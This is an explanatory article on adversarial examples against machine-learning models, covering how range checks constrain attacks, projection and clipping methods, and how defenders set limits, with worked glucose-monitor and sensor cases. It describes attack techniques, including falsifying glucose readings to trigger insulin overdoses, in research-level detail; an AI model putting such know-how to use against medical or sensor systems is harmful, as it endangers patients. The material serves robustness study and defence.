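# How input range checks and constraints change the cost of crafting adversarial examples

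## What is an adversarial example, and what does an input range check do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker has chosen. The idea is older than deep learning. Researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to craft such inputs. NIST classes them as evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and modifies the data it receives in use.

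An input range check tests whether each value in an input lies between a lower and an upper limit. Engineers mostly install it to catch broken sensors and typing errors. An attacker's input must pass the same test, so the check rules out some of the attacker's options. Whether this makes an attack noticeably harder depends on what the limits exclude and how much harm is possible within them.

### A falsified glucose reading

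Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, which sends a reading to a phone app about every five minutes. A model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app recommends an insulin dose from that prediction. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan et al., 2024) simulates an attacker who breaks into the Bluetooth link and raises the readings. The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose for a patient whose glucose is normal or low. The app would then recommend insulin the patient does not need, which can cause a fatal overdose.

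*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, gives the example of a prediction that moves from 90 to 210 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The first value is normal, and the second is above both of the usual thresholds for a high reading, 125 for a fasting patient and 180 two hours after a meal.

A range check does little to stop this attack. The attacker simulated in 2024 kept every false reading at or below 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the patient records, so any lower limit would have rejected at least one genuine reading. Even with false readings capped at 499 mg/dL, the attack succeeded on 28% to 100% of readings, depending on the patient, the time since the last meal and whether the true level was normal or low.

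### Loss, budget and norms

Most attacks use the model's loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the right answer. For a glucose model, a natural choice is the squared error. If the true value is 90 and the model predicts 210, the loss is 120², or 14,400. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a wrong answer and adjusts the input to reduce the loss measured against that answer.

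Researchers usually limit how far the input may move. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the common definition: if x is the original input and δ is the change, then x + δ is an adversarial example when the model gets it wrong and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Four norms are in common use. Suppose an attacker leaves two glucose readings alone and raises the next two by 30 and 40 mg/dL, so that δ = (0, 0, 30, 40).

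| Norm | What it measures | Value for this δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 70 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 50 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 40 |

The choice of norm determines which attacks are allowed. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), the newest study in the glucose series, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 20 mg/dL for two of its attacks. Such a budget rules out the change in the table but allows raising all four readings by 20 mg/dL, even though that change is larger in the ℓ1 norm (80 mg/dL against 70).

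The feasible set is all the altered inputs that stay within the budget and pass the checks, and it can be empty. The 2026 study also keeps falsified fasting readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL. Taken literally, that range and the budget of 20 leave no feasible reading when the true one is 90, because the highest the budget allows is 110.

Image researchers usually justified keeping the change small by saying that a person should not notice it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers work under such a rule. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and the audience will tolerate it. The NIST taxonomy describes a similar case, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial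 phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. For sensor data, then, a limit on the size of the change needs its own justification. Often the best one available is the check itself, because a false reading only has to be close enough to the truth to avoid being rejected.

### Three kinds of check

Automatic weather stations provide examples of the main kinds of check. Zahumenský (2004) suggested specific limits for each in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to an expert team of the World Meteorological Organization.

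The loosest check is a fixed range for each value. For example, air temperature must lie between −80 and +60 °C, regardless of the season or the other instruments' readings. Relational rules come next and link several values, such as the rule that the dew point cannot exceed the air temperature. Limits tied to recent readings come last. Under one such limit, a new air temperature fails if it differs from the previous one-minute value by more than 3 °C.

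On a humid day with an air temperature of 20 °C and a dew point of 19 °C, a false air temperature of 70 °C fails the fixed range check. A false 35 °C passes the range check and the dew-point rule but fails the step limit, because it is a jump of 15 degrees. A false 18 °C passes the range check and the step limit and fails only the dew-point rule. The kinds of check run roughly from loose to strict, but none makes the others redundant, and a generous threshold can make any of them useless. An attacker who can also falsify the dew point can satisfy the dew-point rule by reporting an air temperature of 18 °C and a dew point of 17 °C.

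Limits on how far a reading may move from recent ones can vary over time. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's manual for temperature and salinity sensors (IOOS, 2020) gives the example of a limit of three standard deviations, computed over the previous 25 hours, which allows larger jumps when recent readings have varied more. The manual requires a fixed-range test and strongly recommends a rate-of-change test. It only suggests a test across several variables, which it says probably nobody was running in real time.

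A check can also test the model's output. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for a model that predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left before it fails. An attacker who wants to hide a failing machine raises the prediction, and the higher number is still well within any fixed range. Because a machine's remaining life should not increase as it wears, ConfGuard compares each prediction with the machine's own recent ones. The predictions should stay level or fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. ConfGuard compares against only those earlier predictions that passed the check, so an attack it has caught cannot shift the baseline.

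The weather and ocean checks were meant to catch faults, which are not deliberate. A broken thermometer that reports 300 °C is easy to catch, but an attacker who knows the limit will report a value below it.

### Rejecting and clipping

When a value fails the range check, the system can either reject it, so that the model never receives it, or clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest limit. Suppose a glucose app has a ceiling of 499 mg/dL and an attacker sends 700. Rejection would leave a gap in the record, while clipping would give the model a reading of 499. Clipping therefore protects the model from absurd values but does much less against an attacker who wants high readings, because 499 may serve nearly as well as 700.

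Many systems do something in between. IOOS has operators keep the data and flag it. A temperature beyond what the sensor can produce gets "fail", and one outside the operator's narrower range gets "suspect". ConfGuard abstains and passes the case to a human planner.

Rejecting inputs leaves gaps in the data, which an attacker may want. Under Zahumenský's rules, a station discards raw samples that fail the checks and records the whole minute as missing if fewer than about two thirds remain. At six samples a minute, three bad samples are enough to lose the minute. Arunkumar and colleagues treat forcing the system to abstain as a second goal for the attacker, alongside causing a wrong maintenance decision.

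Attackers also clip values. In post-hoc clipping, the attacker computes a change ignoring the limits, then cuts the values back into range. A constraint-aware attacker searches only among permitted inputs from the start, often by projection, which moves each trial point to the nearest permitted one.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

NIST separates an attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge, and the 2024 glucose case shows why. The attacker can change only the sensor readings, not the meal or insulin dose data. But a compromised phone lets the attacker read that data and choose false sensor readings that agree with it.

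An attacker's capability can also vary by degree. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) covers sensors that count pedestrians in a city, with a conservation rule that ties the flows together. It reports that the rule removes most of the useful attack space when the attacker controls one or two devices. The rule's advantage shrinks steadily as that number rises to 20, about a third of the deployment.

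Attackers are classified by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how the loss changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

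Once checks are in place, it also matters whether the attacker knows the limits, what normal data look like, and whether a separate detector screens for unusual inputs. Standard labels such as "black-box" don't reliably indicate which of these the attacker knows. The attacker in the 2024 glucose study counts as black-box and has no access to the training data, but the ceiling of 499 came from patient records, so in effect the attacker knew something about normal data. In the 2026 study, some attackers have the full model but don't know that a detector exists. Arunkumar and colleagues test the most informed attacker, who knows the permitted range, the thresholds and the policy for deciding what maintenance is due. The limits are often the easiest of these to learn. IOOS, for example, tells operators they must publish their thresholds along with the data.

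### What "cost" can mean

A check may raise the attacker's cost in several senses, and a rise in one need not show up in another.

- The size of the change, in one of the four norms. If a check blocks the smallest change that works, the attacker needs a larger one.
- The attack success rate at a fixed budget. This is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal and passes the checks. The usual formula, as Dyrmishi and colleagues give it, counts only whether the model errs, so an input that any check would have stopped can still score as a success.
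- Computing time. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a testing tool, AURORA, that measures this separately from success.
- Queries to the model. NIST puts the need of recent black-box methods at typically under 1,000. That is trivial against a fast online service. An attacker who could try guesses only through a live glucose monitor, at one reading every five minutes, would need about three and a half days for 1,000.
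- Data to be collected, such as records from which to infer the limits or to train a substitute model.
- The damage still reachable. An attack may succeed as often as before and achieve less each time.

Damage is the hardest to measure. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues multiplied the squared shift in the prediction by a severity weight: 64 if the model mistakes low glucose for high, 32 if it mistakes normal for high, and only 2 if it mistakes normal for low. The move from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 14,400 = 460,800. They chose the weights themselves because they had no medical specialists to set them, so the scores can rank attacks but are weak evidence of actual harm.

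AURORA also combines costs into one score. It gives a successful attack less weight once the altered input has moved beyond a plausible distance, and adds penalties for invalid category values. A combined score is useful for comparing models but less useful for judging a check, because it doesn't show which cost has gone up.

### Why images are an unusual case

Much of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from images, where it is easy to keep an input valid. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) describes an image as a list of D numbers, each between 0 and 1. Apart from the budgets the paper imposes, that range is the only limit on the attacker, and each number can take any value within it regardless of its neighbours. An ordinary image file cannot store a value outside the range, so a range check on pixels would reject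 nothing.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts images, for which clipping at the boundary is enough, with tables that mix continuous, whole-number and categorical columns, each with its own range. A network-traffic table, for example, might store the protocol as a set of columns, with a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 for the rest. An image-style attack that changes these columns by 0.1 produces a flow that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, but no such flow exists. Silva and colleagues count an input like this as invalid, because switching protocols means changing one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

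The norms used to measure changes to images also work poorly for data such as loan applications. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat. But Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application has size 1 in ℓ0, the smallest possible change, and a lender could correctly refuse the loan because of it.

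## How do range limits change the attacker's optimisation problem?

A white-box attacker can write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem, and a range check adds one condition to it. The problem comes in two versions, both of which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) state in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. In one version the attacker has a fixed perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging input within it:

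maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and l ≤ x + δ ≤ u

In the other, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the model err:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the model being wrong on x + δ and l ≤ x + δ ≤ u

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the features, and the condition containing them is the range check. Removing that condition gives the problem without limits. The set of inputs that pass the check is called a box, because it is a rectangle with two features and a rectangular block with three. Most of the shortcuts described below work because each feature's permitted interval stays the same whatever values the other features take.

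Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial images for neural networks, already required every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Later work mostly changed how well attackers search within that range.

### A smaller feasible set never makes the attack cheaper

Adding or tightening range limits can increase the smallest change an attacker needs or leave it the same, but cannot reduce it, because any adversarial example that passes a range check would also work without the check. The minimum stays the same when at least one of the smallest unrestricted attacks already lies in range. If no adversarial example lies in range, no attack can succeed. Likewise, with a fixed perturbation budget, limits can only reduce the largest loss the attacker can cause or leave it unchanged.

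This applies to the true minimum, the smallest change that works, which attackers rarely find. Computing it is NP-hard for neural networks, and exact methods are too slow for large ones. An attack program returns a change that works, but a smaller one may exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum.

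Capping how far each value can move only removes options, yet it can raise an attack's measured success rate, because a search without the cap may miss attacks that a capped search finds. Shirian and colleagues gave attacks on images a fixed ℓ1 budget, then added such a cap. Against the image classifier ViT-B/16, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every attack found under the cap was also available without it, so the uncapped search had missed some. More searching narrows such gaps. On another classifier, ResNet-50, the capped attack led by 4 percentage points after one run and by 2 points when the best of five runs was used.

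Measuring how much harder a range check makes the attack requires a good search for adversarial examples both with and without the limits. The check looks stronger than it is if the search under the limits is poor, while a poor baseline search without them can hide a real effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a model multiplies three features by 4, 2 and 1, adds the results, and changes its decision once this score has risen by 2.0. The range check accepts values from 0 to 1. The features start at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so they can rise by at most 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Lowering any feature would lower the score, so the attacker only wants to raise them.

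Without range limits, a simple formula gives the smallest change the attacker needs, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes for linear classifiers in general. If the attacker minimises the sum of the changes (ℓ1), it is best to change only the feature with the largest weight, raising it by 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. If the attacker minimises the largest single change (ℓ∞), it is best to raise all three features equally, by 2.0 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.286.

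Neither plan passes the check, because the first feature can rise by only 0.2. Under ℓ1, the attacker now raises the first feature by that 0.2, which adds 0.8 to the score, and the second by its limit of 0.5, which adds another 1.0. The last 0.2 of the score has to come from the third feature, which must rise by 0.2. The total change is 0.9.

Under ℓ∞, the first feature again contributes 0.8 before reaching its limit. The other two both rise by an amount t. Their combined contribution, 2t + t, must equal the remaining 1.2, so t = 0.4, which is exactly the most the third feature can rise.

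| Norm | Least change without limits | Least change with limits |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.286 | 0.4 |

With the check, the attacker needs a larger perturbation under every norm, but the increase is 31% under ℓ2 and 80% under ℓ1. A percentage increase therefore means little unless the norm is also stated.

The extra perturbation that range limits require also grows with the rise in score the attacker needs. Under ℓ1, the first 0.8 of the rise takes 0.25 of perturbation per point, the next 1.0 takes 0.5 per point, and the last 0.4 takes 1 per point. All three features are then at their upper limits, and the score has risen by 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.2, the most it can. If the model changed its decision only at a rise of 2.4, no attack would exist in range, however large the perturbation budget.

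A looser limit can remove the effect completely. If the check accepted values up to 2 for the first feature, that feature would have room of 1.2, and the unlimited solution would pass under every norm in the table. Room of 0.5 would have been enough. The effect depends on the room left on the influential features, and tight limits on the third feature would not have made up for a loose one on the first.

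Post-hoc clipping does badly here. The unlimited ℓ1 solution raises the first feature by 0.5, to 1.3. Clipping cuts it back to 1.0, so the score rises by 0.8 instead of 2.0. The attacker loses 0.3 of the change and doesn't apply it to another feature. Shirian and colleagues write that, in their setting, clipping discards change without letting the search reallocate it. An attacker who kept the same total of 0.5 but moved the 0.3 to the second feature would have raised the score by 1.4, which is much closer to 2.0. A later section covers measurements of how much success real attacks lose to clipping.

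An attacker doesn't need to clip out-of-range values when the model is linear. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) showed how to find the smallest in-range change that alters the classification under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, or establish that none exists, in O(d log d) time for d features. They noted that the main attacks then in use clipped their results instead.

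### Projection at each step

A neural network usually behaves almost linearly near any one input, and the gradient of the loss gives the weights of the local linear approximation. An attacker can use the gradient to choose a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds the limits to this loop by moving each new point to the nearest one in the feasible set. Despite the name, the attacker often increases the loss. Each new gradient is computed at a permitted input, so the attacker can find which changes still help once some features have reached their limits. In the worked example, the first step might push the first feature to its limit. Later steps would push it past the limit and projection would return it, while the other two features continued to rise.

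If a range check is the only constraint, projection means clipping each feature to its allowed range. Carlini and Wagner warned that even this can disrupt search methods that use earlier steps to choose the next one, such as those with momentum, because the methods don't account for how clipping moves the point.

A budget makes projection harder because the nearest point must satisfy both the range check and the budget. Under ℓ1, all features share one budget, so if the range check limits the change to one feature, the unused budget can go to the others. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the budget first and clipped to the range afterwards. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the exact projection and shows that the earlier method can leave part of the budget unused.

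The exact rule is short. Let aᵢ be the size of the change proposed for feature i, and rᵢ the room that feature has in the proposed direction. The projection keeps a change of size

max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ))

in the same direction. It subtracts one number λ from every proposed change, drops any change that would fall below zero, and cuts the rest to the available room. If cutting alone brings the total within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the value at which the changes that remain add up to exactly ε.

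Finding λ is easy because the total falls in straight segments as λ grows. The slope changes only where a feature comes off its limit or reaches zero, so it changes at most twice per feature. Sorting these points and going through them in order finds λ in O(d log d) time. Projecting onto the ℓ1 budget without a range check takes time of the same order, so the limits add almost nothing to the computing time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already derived the form of the solution in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, but Croce and Hein note that they did not analyse its complexity.

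To see the difference, suppose the budget is 0.9 and a gradient step would raise the three features from before by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Method | Changes kept | Total change | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget first, then range | 0.2, 0.25, 0 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Range first, then budget | 0.17, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.9 | 1.87 |
| Exact projection | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Projecting onto the budget first subtracts 0.35 from each change, leaving 0.65, 0.25 and 0. The range check then cuts the 0.65 to 0.2, so half the budget goes unused. Reversing the order uses the whole budget but reduces the change to the first feature, which could have kept its full 0.2. The exact projection uses λ = 0.1 and, with these numbers, gives the successful attack with the smallest total change, 0.9. In general, it guarantees only the feasible point nearest to the proposal, which may not have the highest score.

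### What sequential projection hides

The lost budget in the table reflects a general result. Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ℓ1 budget and then clipping never ends farther from the original input than the exact projection does, and under fairly weak conditions ends strictly closer. The points this method misses, which they describe as hidden from the attack, lie towards the outer edge of the feasible set, where an attacker has used the full budget and can expect the most damage.

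The effect is largest when a step changes few features, because each change is then large and more likely to exceed a limit. In simulations with random inputs, steps that changed fewer than about 50 values ended far inside the feasible set under the shortcut but stayed on its edge under the exact projection. The existing SLIDE attack was particularly affected because it changed only 31 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image at a time.

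Switching to the exact projection improved almost every attack tested, though the gain was slight for the older ones. ℓ1-APGD, the attack introduced in the same paper, benefited more. It also adjusts its step size and the number of features it changes during the attack, so only part of its advantage over earlier attacks comes from the projection. With 100 iterations and a budget of 12, it outperformed every competing attack on all but one of twelve image classifiers.

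These gains made some defences look less robust. One classifier, trained to resist changes in several norms, had a published accuracy of 53% under ℓ1 attack. A set of attacks that included ℓ1-APGD reduced that to 46.5%. Part of the apparent robustness had come from attacks that searched the feasible set badly, although other weaknesses in the earlier evaluation may have contributed.

The problem also affects attackers without access to gradients. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Its original version creates a change that uses the full budget, then clips it into range. Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly for ℓ1, so they made each trial change three times larger and projected the result to satisfy the budget and range together. On all twelve classifiers, the revised attack beat the two other black-box methods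 they tested, with 5,000 queries per image.

### Why limits spread the best step over more features

Range limits also change which direction the attacker should move in. Suppose the model is locally linear and the attacker wants the largest rise in the loss for a given ℓ1 budget. Without limits, the attacker should put the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight. With limits, Croce and Hein prove that the best step changes the features in order of weight, largest first, and moves each one to the limit of its range until the budget runs out, which may leave the last feature short of its limit.

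This rule gives the ℓ1 solution in the worked example. In an image with random pixel values, each value can move 0.5 on average in the direction the attacker wants, so a budget of 12 moves about 24 of them to their limits. The exact expected number of features changed is 24.67, compared with 1 without range limits. Real images are not random, so their count depends on how close the influential pixels already are to black or white.

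With sensor data, range limits should likewise force an attacker to falsify several readings instead of changing one heavily, whenever the most useful reading is near its ceiling. If each reading comes from a separate device, the attacker has to compromise more devices, which could add more difficulty than the increase in the norm reflects. If one compromised link carries all the readings, falsifying several may be hardly any harder than falsifying one.

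ℓ1-APGD uses the result by starting with steps that change a fifth of all values and reducing that share as the search settles down. In its strongest form it first searches with three times the permitted budget, then twice, and finally the real one. It keeps to the pixel range throughout. The early phases break the budget on purpose to find a good region, and projection then brings the point back inside.

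### Why ℓ∞ is easier

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each feature may move by up to ε, regardless of how far the others move. The budget therefore acts as a second range check, centred on the original values. A feature at x with limits 0 and 1 may take any value from the larger of 0 and x − ε to the smaller of 1 and x + ε. Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the budget and the range limits one after the other, in either order, gives the same result as clipping to their overlap.

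In the worked example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 and no range check would let the attacker raise all three features by 0.4. Clipping reduces the first change to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0.4. The score rises by exactly 2.0, and the result is the smallest in-range attack in the table. Clipping wastes none of the budget, because the first feature's unused allowance could not have been transferred to the others.

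The proof holds only if the two intervals overlap. They always do when the original input is in range, as every genuine image is. They do not overlap in the glucose example with an empty feasible set, where the budget stops at 110 mg/dL and the range starts at 125. Clipping to the budget and then to the range gives 125, which breaks the budget, while the reverse order gives 110, which breaks the range. A program that clips in sequence will return one of these values without warning that the problem has no solution.

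Clipping only at the end of an attack on a neural network can be unreliable, even under ℓ∞, because the guarantee of exactness covers a single projection and not the whole search. An attack that ignores the limits until the end computes its gradients at inputs the system would reject, and the useful directions may be different at permitted inputs.

Under ℓ2 the features share a budget again, and projecting onto the budget and the range one after the other is not exact in general. Liang and colleagues prove that either order gives a feasible point. In their experience, applying the range first and the budget second comes much closer to the exact answer. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks for testing image classifiers, uses that order.

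Further limits on individual features fit into the same scheme. To combine the pixel range, an ℓ1 budget and their cap on each change, Shirian and colleagues gave every feature the tighter of its two limits, then applied the rule with λ as before. A limit on how far a reading may move from a fixed reference value would work the same way. A rule that relates features to one another generally would not, because the permitted interval for one feature then depends on another's value. Attacks under such rules need other methods.

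### A change of variables with tanh

Projection moves a point back into the allowed range after it has left. An attacker can instead parameterise the input so that it always stays within the range, as Carlini and Wagner did for attacks that look for the smallest successful change.

An attacker can handle range limits by putting the clipping inside the model, so that the search can move values past their limits but the rest of the model only receives clipped values. However, the search can get stuck. Once a value is well past its limit, moving it a little doesn't change the clipped value, so the gradient for that feature is zero and gives no indication that bringing the value back would help.

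Their solution replaces each pixel by a new variable w, with

pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as w goes from very negative to very positive, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can let w take any value and use a standard optimiser that doesn't enforce limits.

The same method works for any fixed range. For glucose readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL, the midpoint is 312 and each limit is 187 away, so the attacker would set the reading to 312 + 187 × tanh(w). The reading is 312 at w = 0, about 492 at w = 2 and about 498 at w = 3. Changes in w have less effect near the limits, so raising w by 0.01 adds almost 2 mg/dL near w = 0 but only about 0.02 near w = 3. Unlike with clipping, the gradient never falls all the way to zero, but a search can still be slow to move a value away from a limit. A value exactly at a limit would need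 an infinite w, and Carlini and Wagner adjusted the formula slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

The new variable keeps the image within the allowed range but does not limit the size of the change. They minimised a sum of two terms, the distance from the original image and a constant c times a measure of how far the model was from giving the attacker's chosen answer. A small c keeps the change small but may leave the attack unsuccessful. To choose c for their comparison of methods, they ran 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. This takes a lot of computing time, although most runs came close to their final result within the first 1,000 steps.

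In Carlini and Wagner's tests on images of handwritten digits, the choice of objective mattered more than the method of enforcing the range limits. They compared projection, clipping inside the model and tanh, using randomly chosen target answers. With their best objective, which compares the model's raw scores for different answers, all three methods succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 change was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping inside the model. When the objective used the model's output probabilities instead, projection succeeded on 74% of attempts and tanh on 44%. Tanh was not clearly better than projection with either objective.

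The tanh method also works poorly with an ℓ1 penalty. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) added one to the same attack. A larger penalty should result in fewer changed pixels, but with tanh, its strength had little effect on the resulting images. *EAD* therefore returned to a form of projection. After each gradient step, the attack shrinks every pixel's total change by a fixed amount, resets to zero any change smaller than that amount, and clips the result into range.

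Neither tanh nor projection onto a box forces values to be whole numbers. An image file stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem and then rounded the result. Rounding can undo a very small change. When that broke an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. The whole-number requirement matters far more for table columns that allow only 0 or 1, because there is no nearby value to round to.

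### The box-constrained step of the FAB attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, solves a problem like the worked example at every step. It approximates the network with a linear model at the current point, which makes the nearby decision boundary flat. It then uses Hein and Andriushchenko's O(d log d) method to find the nearest point on that flat boundary that is inside the box.

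An older attack, DeepFool, also uses a linear approximation, but it moves to the surface as if there were no limits and then clips. In the worked example, the shortest unlimited ℓ2 move raises the features by 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095. After clipping, the score rises by 1.28 instead of 2.0. DeepFool can repeat the step, but progress is slow because most of each further move is in the first feature, which is already at its limit. Without any overshoot, the score would rise by only about 1.95 after eleven steps, while FAB raises it by 2.0 in one.

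Sometimes no point in the box reaches the surface, as when the example required a rise of 2.4. FAB then moves every feature that affects the score to its limit in the direction that helps, which takes it to the corner of the box closest to the surface. In the example, this raises the score by 2.2. The attack could not succeed if the model were truly linear, but with a neural network the surface is only an estimate of the real boundary. FAB therefore computes a new estimate from its new position, and the real boundary may turn out to pass inside the box.

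The rest of the method keeps the change small. At each step, FAB finds the permitted point on the surface nearest to its current position and the one nearest to the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Both points are in the box, so their average is too. Because the linear estimate often stops just short of the real boundary, FAB then moves slightly past the surface and clips the result to the box. Whenever the model misclassifies the new point, FAB saves it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and searches for a closer one.

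Because FAB looks for the smallest change that succeeds, one run shows whether the attack works at any budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. A tester can therefore estimate the effect of a range check by running FAB once with the limits and once without, then comparing the smallest changes found for each input. Both are upper bounds on the true minimum, so their difference is only an estimate of how much more an attacker must change the input because of the check.

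Handling the limits exactly takes little computing time. Each FAB iteration runs the network forwards twice and backwards once, which takes far longer than the projection for all but shallow networks. For an attacker with full access to the model, a fixed range check may force a larger change or rule out the attack, but it barely slows the search.

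## Where do the limits come from, and what do tight limits cost the defender?

Defenders have a reason to set tight limits, because an attacker may have to change more when the limits leave less room around genuine values. But tight limits also reject genuine inputs. How many they reject depends largely on whether the designer took the limits from an instrument, a reference work or past data.

### Instruments, references and past data

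Some limits exclude only impossible values. The Mini-Cog, a short screening test for dementia, produces scores from 0 to 5, so a recorded 7 must be an entry error. *Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment Domains and Routine Inflammatory Indices*, a study of frailty in older patients, uses the scoring ranges of six such tests as limits. These limits never reject a genuine score, but an attacker can still choose any score the test can produce.

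Limits based on physics or geometry can still cause errors if they rely on a simplification. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) describes software that checks labelled railway data for mistakes. One check flags objects marked above the horizon. Because it treats the ground as flat, it can raise false alarms.

Clinical references leave more to judgement. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* counts a body mass index (BMI) between 12 and 70 as plausible, and 99.91% of the values in its records of people with type 2 diabetes fell in that range. *Value of measuring waist circumference in primary care* accepted only 17 to 50, because values outside that range might be errors. It removed less than 2% of records for problems with height, weight or BMI. Some seriously underweight people have a BMI of 16, which only the first range accepts.

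The right limits also depend on the patient. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* treats a BMI above 35 as implausible, which would make no sense for adults. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a length of 1 metre, which is plausible across a hospital's patients but not for a newborn. A single range for everyone has to be wide enough for the most unusual group, so an attacker can change any patient's values to anything within that wide range.

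Designers who have no reference for the limits can use the smallest and largest values seen so far. Saini, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified AI System for Data Quality Control and DataOps Management*, describe a system at the asset manager BlackRock that flags any value outside the minimum and maximum of the previous ten observations. If the next value comes from the same process, without a trend or ties, each of the eleven values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the chance that the new one is flagged is 2/11, or 18%. With n earlier observations the chance is 2/(n + 1), so bringing the average down to 0.1% takes about 2,000 observations.

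Saini and colleagues tried the check on bond index data with 21 numerical features, and it was the only one of their checks to raise an alert. They took the alert as a sign of possible anomalies. But chance alone could easily have produced it, and a rising index will keep setting new maxima.

An upper limit set at the 99th percentile rejects about 1% of genuine values by design, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that share.

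### Age-adjusted blood pressure limits

A limit can come from respectable medical sources and still be the wrong kind of limit. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered answers plausible. One caps systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, at 140 mmHg for people under 60, 150 for those aged 60 to 79, and 160 for those 80 and over.

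Liu attributes these limits to the medical literature, adjusted for age. But doctors commonly use 140 as the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, so a cap at 140 rejects readings that are unhealthy but possible. A 50-year-old with a genuine reading of 165 would fail the check, even though a model of mortality should take that reading into account. The cap would stop an attacker from making a healthy 50-year-old look hypertensive, but it would also reject people who really are hypertensive.

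The study isn't consistent about the limit either. Its appendix uses a range of 80 to 200 mmHg and gives a rise from 120 to 144 as a plausible change, which would exceed the cap for anyone under 60. None of the 50 features it lists is a blood pressure reading, so the cap cannot have affected the attack results.

### Sound and complete rule sets

An input is valid if it could occur in normal use. A rule set is sound if it accepts only valid inputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. The blood pressure cap is incomplete because it rejects readings that real patients have. A range of −80 to +60 °C for air temperature is close to complete but not sound, since it accepts 45 °C in a polar winter.

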